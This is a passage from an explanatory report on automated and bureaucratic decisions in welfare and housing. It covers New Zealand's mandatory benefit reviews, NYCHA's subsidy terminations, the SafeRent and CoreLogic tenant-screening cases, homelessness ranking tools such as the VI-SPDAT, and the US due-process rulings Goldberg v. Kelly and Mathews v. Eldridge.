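New Zealand's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* took effect on 2 March 2026. It requires the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which runs the country's benefits, to review certain payments at least every 52 weeks. These payments include the Disability Allowance, the Supported Living Payment for disabled people and carers, and the Accommodation Supplement, which helps with housing costs. MSD expects to check about 330,000 people a year.

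The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) must give each person at least 20 working days' notice. If the person "fails to comply", MSD must suspend their payments, and after another eight weeks it must usually cancel them. The Act allows automated systems to make decisions about these reviews. MSD's design document, *Mandatory Reviews*, divides the work between software and staff.

| What the person does | What happens next | Who or what acts |
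|---|---|---|
| Confirms that nothing has changed | The payment continues and the review date moves on | Mostly software |
| Reports a change | The claim is updated | A member of staff |
| Asks for more time | The date moves by up to 20 working days, or the person is exempted | A member of staff |
| Does not respond | The payment stops on the review date | Software |

The software does not score people or make predictions. Its design also has no outcome for someone who reports a change on time but is still waiting for a staff member when the review date arrives.

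The Act made that situation likely. A claimant has to reply before the date by which MSD must have finished the review, so staff have no time to process a reply that arrives on the last day, even though it is on time. MSD may skip a review if one of its automated systems is disrupted in the 20 working days before the deadline, but the Act has no such exception for a staff shortage.

MSD had a version of this problem before the Act was passed. It was sending out similar forms, and in May 2025 Nic Dorward, a member of the public, asked about people whose payments had stopped although they had returned their forms on time. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) replied on 12 June, twelve days before the bill's final vote, that it had no system to track whether forms had come back and no official advice on how to prevent such suspensions. It could not say how many people were affected without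 going through individual files.

### Winter Energy Payments

The first failure to become public was a mistake in the Act. When someone misses a review, MSD must suspend all their benefits except those on a list of protected payments. Ordinary pensions are on the list, but the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, was left off. A pensioner who missed a review of her Disability Allowance therefore lost her winter payment as well.

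MSD had meant the winter payment to continue, but nobody obtained an explicit decision to protect it, according to *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (Waatea News, 2026), an account of the ministry's internal review. New Zealand's software exactly followed a new law that did not match the policy, whereas Australia's software had not been changed to reflect a new law.

An MSD staff member asked about the missing payments on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. Over the next three months, other staff, clients and MPs' offices asked too. MSD treated each query as a separate case and answered that the system was working as the law required. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) reports that the internal review called this answer "technically correct" but found that the queries should have prompted someone to ask whether the law was working as intended.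 Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first query.

The final count was 16,270 people on New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or the Veteran's Pension, up from an earlier 14,862. The groups MSD missed at first included 588 people who should not have received a review form because the payment under review was already suspended. The most anyone was owed was NZ$301.06.

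Many of these pensioners may have missed the deadline. Checking whether their forms had arrived would not have helped them, because the winter payment should have continued either way.

### Forms that arrived on time

The second failure was a backlog. The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80 per cent did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Staff had to work through all of these changes. Only about 46 per cent of people replied online, and paper forms took longer.

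A routine software update then disrupted the emails that tell people they have a new message in their online account. More people contacted MSD directly, which left staff less time to process forms. The software fault added to a backlog that came mainly from a bad forecast.

As the review dates passed, the software suspended payments to people whose forms were still waiting to be processed. On a plain reading, the Act did not call for these suspensions, because it orders one when the claimant fails to comply, and these people had complied.

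Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner, took his documents to his local service centre on 21 July, a week before his deadline. Four days later he received a letter, dated the day of his visit, saying his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances. His next fortnightly payment was about $200 short, which he described as "a week's groceries". He had lost both his Disability Allowance and his Winter Energy Payment, through separate errors. The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) confirmed that he had been on time and repaid him the following week. *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (Oliver, 2026) recounts the case from reporting by the public broadcaster RNZ.

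MSD found that it had suspended payments to 2,460 people on main benefits because of the backlog, with average arrears of $390. It separately counted 11,990 affected people who received supplementary help such as the Accommodation Supplement, with average arrears of $140. Some had their payments restored before the next payday and lost nothing, but the largest arrears were close to $3,000, enough to put a tenant well behind on rent. MSD's summary does not give a separate figure for the Accommodation Supplement, so it is unclear how many people fell short on their housing costs.

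The two groups overlap. The Public Service Association, the union for public servants, added them together in *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) and got 14,450 people, which is too high if anyone appears in both.

The union blames the government for cutting more than 700 jobs at MSD, almost a tenth of the workforce, and says the errors would not have happened without the cuts. MSD says it underestimated the work. Both explanations could be true, but underestimating the work was probably the bigger problem. Staff had more than twice as many replies to assess as MSD had planned for, and a workforce a tenth larger would still have struggled.

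Ricardo Menéndez March, a Green MP, described the reviews as an "algorithmic decision-making system that spams beneficiaries" without enough humans to process their replies. He was right about the shortage of staff, but "algorithmic" is an exaggeration if it suggests that a program misjudged who was eligible, because the software only stopped payments whose date had passed.

### What ministers told Parliament

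Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, and Louise Upston, the minister for social development, apologised for the missing winter payments on 18 August. That week, another Green MP, Marama Davidson, asked Luxon whether he was confident that automated decisions and mandatory reviews had not led to main benefits being wrongly cancelled because of processing delays. Luxon said he was, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). On 25 August, Menéndez March asked Upston whether the reviews had wrongly cut any main benefits. She said no, but answered "Possibly" when he asked whether the delays had led to any cuts.

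RNZ reported two days later that they had. MSD admitted that some responses "were not fully processed before their expiry date" and that it had suspended people who had sent everything it asked for. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that Luxon apologised the next day but said his statement to Parliament had been "correct at the time" because he had only just heard about the problem. He did not rely on the fact that Davidson had asked about cancellations and MSD had admitted only to suspensions. His assurance was misleading even if he believed it, because the suspensions had already happened.

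Fourteen months after MSD told Dorward that it could not count these cases without opening the files, it still had no other way to count them. Its staff eventually went through about 51,000 client records one at a time, and MSD published the results on 10 September. Later that month, the Otago Daily Times' *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended* reported that there might be further cases and that the ministry would not say how many.

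### How MSD repaid people

MSD says it has restored payments and paid arrears to everyone it identified, roughly $850,000 for main benefits and $1.7 million for supplementary help. It cleared the backlog in mid-August. People who had lost the winter payment did not have to apply, according to Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update*, a notice from the ministry's benefits service. This was much easier for claimants than Australia's latest compensation scheme, which requires everyone to make a claim.

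The arrears cover only the missing benefit. New Zealand's social security law does not authorise MSD to compensate people for a wrongful suspension, so anyone who took out a loan or paid a late fee in the meantime bears that cost. MSD's chief executive, Debbie Power, apologised and accepted all the review's recommendations. The first is to change the law so the winter payment cannot stop in this way again. The others concern checks that laws match policy, closer monitoring after a change, and independent scrutiny of workload forecasts.

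### The case for reviewing everyone

MSD could already review a claim at any time but did not have to do so regularly. The New Zealand Government (2025) gave this as a reason for the change in a disclosure statement published with the bill. RNZ's *Fifth of beneficiaries paid too little, MSD survey shows* (2024) reported a ministry survey's finding that four in ten people were not getting the right amount, with some getting too much and some too little. A yearly review can help both groups. Someone overpaid by $20 a week owes $1,040 if MSD notices after one year and $3,120 if it notices after three, while someone underpaid by the same amount gets the money two years sooner.

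The 80 per cent who reported a change in 2026 strengthen this argument. Not every change alters the amount due, but MSD was clearly working from a lot of outdated information. MSD expects the checks to take less time once it has been through everyone's details, which seems plausible. But the first round was likely to turn up the most changes, and MSD began it with automatic stops in place. It could have run the first year's reviews without automatic stops and used the results to work out how many staff it needed.

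The reviews did not require stopping payments to people whose forms were waiting to be processed. Stopping payments only when no form had arrived would still have put pressure on people to reply.

### New York's unscanned forms

The New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA) owns the city's public housing, but private firms run some developments day to day under a programme called PACT. Tenants in these buildings move to Section 8, a federal rent subsidy. They pay no more than 30 per cent of their income in rent, and the subsidy covers the rest. Every year they must "recertify" by sending in details of their income and household.

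In June 2026, NYCHA acknowledged that it had fallen behind on scanning and processing these forms and had wrongly ended tenants' subsidies as a result. The private managers then billed tenants for full market rent, according to The Real Deal's *NYCHA paperwork failures spark eviction wave* (2026). Many tenants kept paying their usual share, and the difference built up as arrears.

Leslie Fields, 69, and Stanley Fields are tenant leaders at Linden Houses in East New York, Brooklyn. They told The City Reporter's *Hundreds Threatened With Eviction in Botched NYCHA Paperwork ‘Crisis’* that they had struggled for months to resolve the problem after bills for market rent began to arrive. Leslie Fields had filed the recertification paperwork repeatedly. A tenant in her position has little else to try, and refiling adds to the unprocessed paperwork.

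One tenant was told she owed $45,600, and another reportedly had a balance of $80,000. If the market rent was $1,900 a month more than a tenant's share, for instance, the tenant would owe $45,600 after two years. A household that qualifies for Section 8 could not realistically pay that, and a housing court judge would see a tenant tens of thousands of dollars behind.

### How many tenants, and how many mistakes

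NYCHA ended 42 Section 8 subsidies for failure to recertify in 2024 and 836 in 2025, according to records obtained by the Legal Aid Society, which represents tenants. The increase is roughly twentyfold partly because the 2024 figure was so small, and some of the 836 households may really have failed to send in their forms. NYCHA has also been moving more of its buildings to Section 8, so some increase was to be expected, but not one this large in a single year.

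The number of evictions caused by subsidy errors is even less certain. The company that manages Linden Houses and the nearby Penn-Wortman Houses has filed more than 900 eviction cases there since 2023, but some began before the terminations rose, and tenants also fall behind on rent for other reasons. The New York Legal Assistance Group, a charity, told The City Reporter that within several months it had taken hundreds of calls from PACT tenants with eviction notices linked to recertification. Those calls are better evidence of a link, although one household may call more than once and not every notice leads to a court case.

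NYCHA says the errors mainly affected people who sent their forms by post or handed them in at walk-in centres, which many older tenants prefer to do. It also says it has resolved the backlog and the mistaken balances will be erased. Erasing them would remove the debt, but where a manager has already gone to court, somebody also has to end the case.

The wider argument about PACT continued in December 2026. City Limits' *What Changes for Residents When NYCHA Buildings Shift to Private Management?* (2026) explains that tenants keep their key rights after the switch but should prepare for changes, because the two programmes differ. An opinion piece published the same day, City Limits' *NYCHA Promised Private Management Wouldn't Cost Tenants Their Rights. It Has* (2026), argues that the promise of equal rights has not been kept. It is unclear how many of the disputed eviction cases have ended.

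### A computer fault in 2022 and a clerical one in 2026

NYCHA had made a similar mistake before. The City, a local news site, reported that between August 2021 and March 2022 it sent thousands of termination notices to tenants who staff wrongly believed had not filed their forms. One went to the Reverend Roberto Feliciano, who had lived in his Brooklyn apartment with a subsidy for 20 years. He said he could not sleep and thought he and his wife would end up on the street.

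Officials traced those notices to a computer fault that probably began with an upgrade to the scanning system, according to The Real Deal's *NYCHA sent thousands of false Section 8 termination notices* (2022). In 2026 NYCHA gave a different explanation, a backlog in scanning and processing, which would make the failure clerical. The reports do not establish whether a program or an employee issued each of the later notices, and there is no sign that software wrongly assessed anyone's eligibility.

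The remedy depends on the cause. Engineers can repair a faulty scanning system, but even a perfect one would not have helped tenants in 2025 if their forms had not yet reached it. Both faults looked the same to the tenant, who received a letter saying she had not sent a form that she had sent.

### Where someone could have looked first

The best chance to catch the problem with New Zealand's winter payments was before the bill passed. Anyone who compared the list of protected payments with the payments that pensioners receive could have noticed the gap. But Parliament agreed to the first and second readings on the day the bill was introduced, and its records show no dates for the select committee stage, when MPs would normally examine a bill in detail. The whole process took just over five weeks. Once the bill had passed, a caseworker who checked each suspension against the law would have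 approved it. Only someone free to question the law could have helped, and the employee who asked on 30 April had no quick way to reach such a person.

The backlog needed a much simpler check of whether a form had arrived. Recording that takes moments, while assessing the form may take far longer. Evison handed his papers to MSD in person a week before the deadline. If the staff member there could have marked his record "received", and the software had not stopped payments on marked records, he would have kept his money however long the assessment took.

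NYCHA could have searched the unscanned paperwork or called the tenant before ending a subsidy. American law generally entitles people to a hearing before a benefit ends, but a tenant who has sent in her form may assume the notice is a mistake that will be corrected without her doing anything. In PACT buildings, the private manager could also have checked before going to court. If a tenant pays her usual share every month while her balance grows by the amount of the missing subsidy, the problem is probably with the subsidy, and a call to NYCHA might have confirmed this. The manager had a financial reason to call, since it was more likely to recover the money through a restored subsidy than from a pensioner with a five-figure debt.

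NYCHA could also have noticed the pattern from its own totals. In December 2024 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Housing Authority's Eviction Processes* recommended that NYCHA monitor evictions and eviction filings at PACT developments itself, without relying on reports from the programme. The following year, terminations for failure to recertify rose from fewer than one a week to an average of 16 a week. Even a quarterly check should have led someone to ask whether so many tenants had really stopped sending in their forms.

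## Scores that decide who is offered a home

An eviction case can cause a tenant to lose her current home and can also keep her from renting another. In much of the United States, companies that screen applicants for landlords can report the court filing for seven years, even if the landlord dropped the case because the arrears were an agency's mistake. A landlord who sees the report may reject her without asking what happened.

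By the time anyone corrects a mistaken refusal, the landlord has usually let the flat to someone else. American cities have the same problem when they use scores to decide which homeless people are offered scarce subsidised homes.

### How a screening score is built

Most American landlords, possibly as many as 90 per cent, use some form of screening technology, according to the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025). Applicants usually pay for the screening report through their application fees. Most screening companies search online records automatically and rarely have a person check the results, because that would cost more. A report can therefore include the record of someone with a similar name, much as Maria Keane's file included her sister's wage.

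Credit records show how people have repaid loans, but rarely how they have paid rent. Eviction records often come from court websites and may show only that a landlord filed a case. In Washington, D.C., in 2018, 5.5 per cent of filings led to a formal eviction. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* explains that CrimSAFE, which screens criminal records, puts some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord cannot screen out vandals without also screening out some people who have had a crash.

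Some companies combine such records into a single number. SafeRent Solutions scores applicants between 200 and 800, based on credit history, debts, bankruptcies and evictions. It doesn't disclose how it weighs these factors, even to landlords, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2022) in a lawsuit against the company. The landlord chooses a minimum score in consultation with SafeRent, which then reports whether to accept or decline the applicant.

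Suppose an applicant scores 470. A landlord with a minimum of 500 would decline her. Another might accept anyone between 450 and 499 who pays a larger deposit. A third, with a minimum of 443, would accept her on the usual terms. A human chose each cut-off before she applied, knowing nothing about her.

### Mary Louis's application

In 2021 Mary Louis wanted to leave the home in Malden, Massachusetts, that she had rented for 17 years. She had a federal housing voucher that paid about 69 per cent of her rent directly to her landlord. She told the manager of a nearby complex that her credit was poor, and recalls the manager saying that her son's good credit would make up for it. For more than two months the complex kept asking her for documents, none of which concerned her ability to pay the rent.

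On 27 May a member of staff emailed to say that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. Her SafeRent score was below the complex's minimum, which was 443 according to a press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. By then she had given notice on her old home. On 6 July she offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The reply, sent four minutes later, said "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening" and invited her to reapply when she felt the outcome would be different.

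The score did not account for her voucher. In Massachusetts in 2021, housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month for each voucher holder, while tenants spent $423 on their share of the rent and utilities. If a tenant's income falls, the voucher pays more. Her lawyers argued that old debts were therefore a poor predictor of whether the landlord would get paid. A tenant with a voucher still has to pay her share and look after the flat, but 16 years of good references are better evidence that she will do both than a credit card debt is that she won't.

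The lawyers also argued that the score discriminated by race. In October 2021 the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. A formula that relies heavily on credit history can reject Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates even if it doesn't use race.

Louis's son eventually found her a flat on Facebook Marketplace. It cost $200 more a month and was in a less desirable area, according to Bedayn's *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (2024).

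The other named plaintiff, Monica Douglas, wanted to leave her apartment after a shooting on the site, but another complex refused her on 22 July 2021 because of her SafeRent score. Her record included an eviction from a home that its landlord had wanted for a relative. The complex's management company rejected her first appeal, then accepted her after a local housing group helped her write a second. A landlord could therefore override a SafeRent score, but Louis's landlord had a policy against doing so.

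### A voucher that runs out

According to the complaint, a voucher holder initially has 120 days to find a home, after which she must ask the housing authority for an extension. If it refuses, she loses the voucher.

Suppose a woman receives a voucher on 1 March and applies for a flat two weeks later. If the landlord takes 65 days to answer, about as long as Louis's did, she is refused on 19 May, 41 days before the voucher expires on 29 June. Douglas needed at least 41 days to get her second appeal to the landlord. On that timetable, the woman's appeal would have barely begun when her voucher expired. At the Massachusetts average, she would lose almost $14,000 a year in help with the rent, and she might wait years for another voucher.

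The deadline also affects where people apply. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a charity that joined the lawsuit, said its clients could not risk spending time on applications that were likely to fail. It therefore could not regularly encourage them to try landlords that used SafeRent, although the largest management companies were the most likely to use such services. Figures on rejected applications leave out people who never applied, so they understate the effect of the scores.

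### What the settlement changed

SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. In July 2023, federal judge Angel Kelley allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to continue. She held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

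SafeRent then settled. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) says the settlement is not an admission of liability. The court never decided whether the refusals were discriminatory, although Shelterforce reported that the judge had found that they were. SafeRent maintains that its scores comply with the law and says it settled because litigation is expensive.

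The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) set the total at $2.275 million, of which up to $1.1 million was for the lawyers. The remaining $1.175 million had to cover administration, awards of up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas, and payments to other voucher holders whom landlords in Massachusetts had refused because of their scores. If 400 people made valid claims, each would get less than $2,900, or about 14 months of the extra rent Louis was paying.

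The changes to SafeRent's service may matter more. For five years, SafeRent cannot give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for an applicant with a voucher unless an outside body has found the score valid for voucher holders. It can still send the underlying records. A landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant is not using a voucher. These terms also apply to landlords outside Massachusetts.

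The terms leave a sizeable gap, because SafeRent can still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, as long as it names the source, and a landlord could refuse every applicant whose score is below 600. The terms also don't require landlords to hear appeals. Someone is now more likely to have to read a voucher holder's records before refusing her, but that person may look only at the credit score.

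### A Connecticut refusal that took 14 months to undo

A second case concerned the same company under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CoreLogic's CrimSAFE. The on-site manager saw only that the search had found a record.

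Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. CoreLogic had at first refused to send her the file without a power of attorney, which Mikhail was too disabled to grant. It later agreed to accept proof that a court had made her his conservator, but her copies did not show the required seal. The charge had been withdrawn by April 2017. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a state hearing on Arroyo's discrimination complaint.

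| Applicant | Refused | What happened to the objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Louis | 27 May 2021 | The landlord would not consider it | She rented elsewhere for $200 a month more |
| Monica Douglas | 22 July 2021 | The landlord accepted her second appeal | She stayed in the home she wanted to leave for another 115 days |
| Mikhail Arroyo | 26 April 2016 | His mother took it to a state hearing | He could move in after 423 days |

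Arroyo also sued CoreLogic and lost. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a company that is not a landlord. But such a company is liable only if it directly causes the refusal, and the court found that CoreLogic had not. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted, how far back to look, which employees could see the full record and whether to reject the applicant. The report also included an instruction to the landlord to verify that the records applied to the applicant.

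This is consistent with the earlier ruling on SafeRent. The Connecticut court had evidence from a ten-day trial, whereas Kelley was deciding only whether the plaintiffs' allegations could go forward. The products also differ, since WinnResidential's management could read the criminal record behind the CrimSAFE result, while Louis's lawyers said landlords could not see the information behind a SafeRent score.

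WinnResidential, however, had told the state commission that it did not know the details behind the refusal because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic, in turn, relied on the landlord's judgement, so for months nobody asked whether an unproven shoplifting charge was a good reason to keep a disabled man from living with his mother. The DWP and Wandsworth council had divided responsibility in a similar way in Maya's case.

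The ruling binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. Tenants there will often have to sue the landlord instead, which makes it harder to change a product that hundreds of landlords use. The ruling might also give landlords a reason to read the records, since they are more likely to pay for a mistake.

### Federal retreat and local rules

In 2024 the federal housing department, HUD, advised landlords to judge for themselves whether an applicant would be a good tenant rather than rely on automated results alone. It warned that refusing everyone with a low credit score could be unlawful. The Trump administration removed this guidance in early 2025 and, in April, told agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that look neutral but hurt one group more than others. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* calls 2025 "The Year of Institutional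 Adoption and Deregulation" for AI in housing.

States and cities can still act, and by mid-2025 about 17 states and six local jurisdictions had policies to seal some eviction records. California, for example, makes a case public only if the landlord wins within 60 days of filing. Because a sealed record never reaches the screening company, it can't lead to a bad refusal that someone would then have to review. Sealing would protect a tenant whose landlord sued over an agency's mistake and then dropped the case.

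Philadelphia's law requires landlords to assess each applicant individually, give anyone they reject a copy of the screening report and allow seven days to correct errors. If an applicant shows that the information was wrong, a landlord with more than five units must offer her the next available one, though she may have to wait for somebody to move out. Federal law gives her only the right to see the report and dispute it, and a dispute can take weeks or months. Advocates told Shelterforce that the Philadelphia law is good but hard to enforce.

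### How cities rank homeless people for housing

HUD requires areas that receive its homelessness funding to run a system called coordinated entry. Staff give everyone who seeks help a standard assessment, and the results determine who gets priority for available homes. Before this, a person's chances depended largely on which charity they approached and how hard a caseworker pushed for them.

*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a wider move from eligibility categories to algorithmic ranking. Under fixed criteria, an applicant only has to show that she qualifies. In a ranking, she also has to place above others who qualify, so correcting her score can push someone else down the list.

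For years the usual tool was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). The consultancy OrgCode created it in 2013 with the charity Common Ground, and authorities in at least 40 states adopted versions of it. The common version for single adults has a maximum score of 17. A score of 0 to 3 suggests no housing help, 4 to 7 suggests considering temporary help with rent, and 8 or more suggests considering permanent housing with support.

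Daniel, an invented applicant aged 48, might score as follows.

| Daniel's answer | Points |
|---|---|
| He sleeps in his car | 1 |
| He has been homeless for 14 months | 1 |
| He has been to an emergency department four times in six months | 1 |
| He has no income | 1 |
| He has no regular activities that he enjoys | 1 |
| He lost his home when his marriage broke down | 1 |
| He has chronic heart disease | 1 |
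| He says that abuse or trauma did not cause his homelessness | 0 |
| Total | 7 |

If Daniel's wife had abused him and he told the interviewer, he would score 8 and move into the group considered for permanent housing, but he might not want to tell someone he had just met about the abuse.

San Francisco's own questionnaire is similar but uses different weights. It gave 15 points to people who had been homeless for more than 15 years and nine to those who needed help with daily activities. It also gave 12 points for violence in a person's current living situation, but only to applicants aged 24 or younger. Officials chose these values, and even a perfectly accurate calculation would not show whether a 25-year-old in the same danger should get no points for it. Moon and Guha (2026) argue that researchers should pay more attention to this structure of ranks and weights, and less to the algorithm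 alone.

### Evidence against the VI-SPDAT, and its withdrawal

In 2018, Molly Brown and colleagues examined the records of nearly 1,500 people in a Midwestern community. They found weaknesses in the VI-SPDAT's reliability, which is how similar a person's scores are when they are assessed again. A person's total score also did not predict whether they would return to homeless services after being housed, although the type of housing they received did. Predicting returns is not a complete test of the VI-SPDAT, which was supposed to measure need. But a score that changes between interviews is a poor basis for choosing between Daniel, who scored 7, and someone who scored 8.

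In 2019 the consultancy C4 Innovations studied data from Oregon, Virginia and Washington. White people scored higher on average than people of colour and more often reached the threshold for permanent supportive housing. This gap does not by itself prove bias, since one group could have greater needs. But many of the questions covered problems that white respondents were more likely to report, and people who distrust official agencies may say less about trauma or drug use.

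OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. Its founder, Iain De Jong, said cities had misused it by letting the score decide who got housing. He had intended the score to start a conversation between the homeless person and a caseworker, but some agencies dropped that step, telling him they had no time for it.

Many areas have switched to another questionnaire, the Housing Prioritization Tool. Researchers have only begun to test whether its scores vary by race and gender, so there is little evidence yet that it is fairer. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT with a model that uses public records to predict outcomes such as jail and frequent emergency hospital visits. This spares people some painful questions, but someone who avoids hospitals may look healthier in the records than they are.

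More sophisticated models are not necessarily closer to being useful. Moon and Guha (2024) found in *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* that models for allocating resources depended on unrealistic assumptions and simulated data.

### Workers between the score and the person

Pelle Tracey and Patricia Garcia study the frontline staff who apply these systems. Soonavala and Tracey (2025) draw on that research in a policy memo, *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*, and call for a closer look at how those workers use the rankings. In *After automation*, Tracey and Garcia (2024) argue that the harm these algorithms have done warrants a "reparative approach" that goes further than adjusting a formula.

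Under San Francisco's rules, neither the interviewer nor the caseworker can alter a score. A rejected applicant can ask for a clinical review, but it is slow and requires more personal information, so many people instead wait six months and take the assessment again. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* notes that policymakers recommend a right to challenge algorithmic decisions without going into much detail. A right that takes months to use may do very little for a person living in a tent.

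Workers have more influence before the score exists. They can explain why a question matters, wait until a client trusts them, or hint at which answers will help. San Francisco did not tell its interviewers how the questions were weighted because it feared they would coach clients. The department accepted that coaching could happen anyway, and said that staff do it because they care about their clients.

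Coaching may correct a score that was too low because someone was afraid to answer. It can also move a caseworker's favourite client ahead of a stranger with greater needs. The file looks the same in both cases, so a supervisor cannot tell which has happened. An open override with a written reason would be easier to check. A city that forbids overrides may encourage staff to use their discretion during the interview instead.

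### Consistency and discretion

The best argument for scores is that people often chose unfairly without them. American landlords discriminated long before they had software, which is why Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968. De Jong, though critical of how cities used his tool, said that housing had previously depended on luck, self-advocacy or who came first. A formula gives two people with the same answers the same result. It can also make discrimination easier to prove. Louis's lawyers could represent more than 400 people partly because the same company's scores had counted against all of them.

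Appeals to human judgement are also biased, in favour of people who have help or can argue their own case. Douglas got her apartment after a housing group took up her case, and an equally good tenant without that help might have given up after the first rejection. The Australian Ombudsman saw something similar among jobseekers, whose chances depended on how well they could speak for themselves.

Still, caseworkers seem to know things that simple rules miss. Researchers studied records from homelessness services at a time when caseworkers assigned help without a formula, and treated the decisions that simple rules could not explain as discretion. They estimated that households given more intensive help through this discretion benefited more than randomly chosen households would have. Households given less intensive help did not do correspondingly worse. These findings come from one set of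 records and do not show that every caseworker would choose well.

Compass Family Services, a San Francisco charity, ran a housing programme for new mothers. One of its clients had a newborn with special needs, but her score was too low for Compass to place her in the programme, and its social workers eventually lost touch with her. A rule letting the charity make an exception, with a written reason and someone else's approval, would have kept most of the consistency the city wanted.

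Neither method creates more homes. Of the 11,979 single adults whom San Francisco assessed between July 2018 and June 2021, 69 per cent fell below the threshold for housing priority. In February 2021 the city had 225 supportive homes vacant and ready to occupy, and its most recent count had found 5,180 people sleeping on the streets. A fairer ranking or a faster process could have changed who was offered those homes or how soon they were filled, but there would still have been no home for most of the people sleeping outside.

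## The American rule that a hearing comes before benefits stop

Since 1970, some Americans who already receive benefits have had a constitutional right to a hearing before the government stops paying. For a tenant, continued payments can mean keeping up with the rent throughout the dispute. An applicant for a home has no payment that a city could continue while someone checks her score.

### Goldberg v. Kelly and the people with nothing to live on

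Twenty New Yorkers on welfare brought the case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The city had stopped their payments or, they said, was about to stop them. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he sued.

When the recipients sued, New York did not have to give notice or a hearing before it stopped a payment. The state and city then adopted a procedure in which several people reviewed a case before payments stopped, and the Court had to decide whether that was enough. A caseworker with doubts had to discuss them with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree with the caseworker. The city then sent the recipient a letter with its reasons, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the decision. She could send that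 official a written statement, but she could not meet him or question anyone whose evidence counted against her. If he upheld the decision, payments stopped at once. She could have a "fair hearing" only after that, before an independent state officer who could order the city to repay her. The rules required that hearing within 10 working days, but the government's side admitted that it did not keep to the time limits.

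The Court decided, over three dissents, that the hearing had to come before benefits stopped. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A contractor or taxpayer who loses a government benefit usually has something else to live on, but a welfare recipient does not, and having to look for food and shelter leaves her less able to argue with the agency. Maya, the London mother who became too anxious to open her letters, was in a similar position.

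The city argued that stopping payments promptly saved money, and that hearings beforehand would be wasteful because most people never challenge the decision. Brennan accepted that the rule would cost money and that the government would probably never recover what it paid ineligible people before their hearings. He thought agencies could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying "money that it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". He thought the majority was making a choice that belonged to legislators.

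The hearing can be less formal than a trial, but the recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons and be able to speak in person, present evidence and question witnesses. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Brennan considered written statements unrealistic for most recipients, and he did not trust the caseworker who had built the case to present the recipient's side. In Maria Keane's case, such a hearing would probably have lasted a few minutes, because she could have explained that she had a twin once she saw that the evidence was a wage for "M. Keane".

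According to a footnote in the judgment, states can comply more simply by continuing to pay benefits until the full hearing, which removes the need for a preliminary one. Continued payment puts the cost of a slow hearing on the agency.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and its three factors

George Eldridge had received disability insurance, which American workers earn through payroll taxes, since 1968. In 1972 he returned a questionnaire stating that his condition had not improved. A state agency consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, then told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. He disputed part of this in writing, but the agency did not change its conclusion, and his payments stopped after July. He argued that Goldberg entitled him to a hearing before they stopped.

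The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. It set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
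3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability insurance does not depend on need, so a worker who loses it might have savings, a working spouse or a private pension. The decision is usually based on doctors' reports, which are easier to judge on paper than a welfare recipient's account of her household. Eldridge could also see his file and answer the agency's provisional view before it became final. On cost, the Court expected almost everyone to ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and warned that the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

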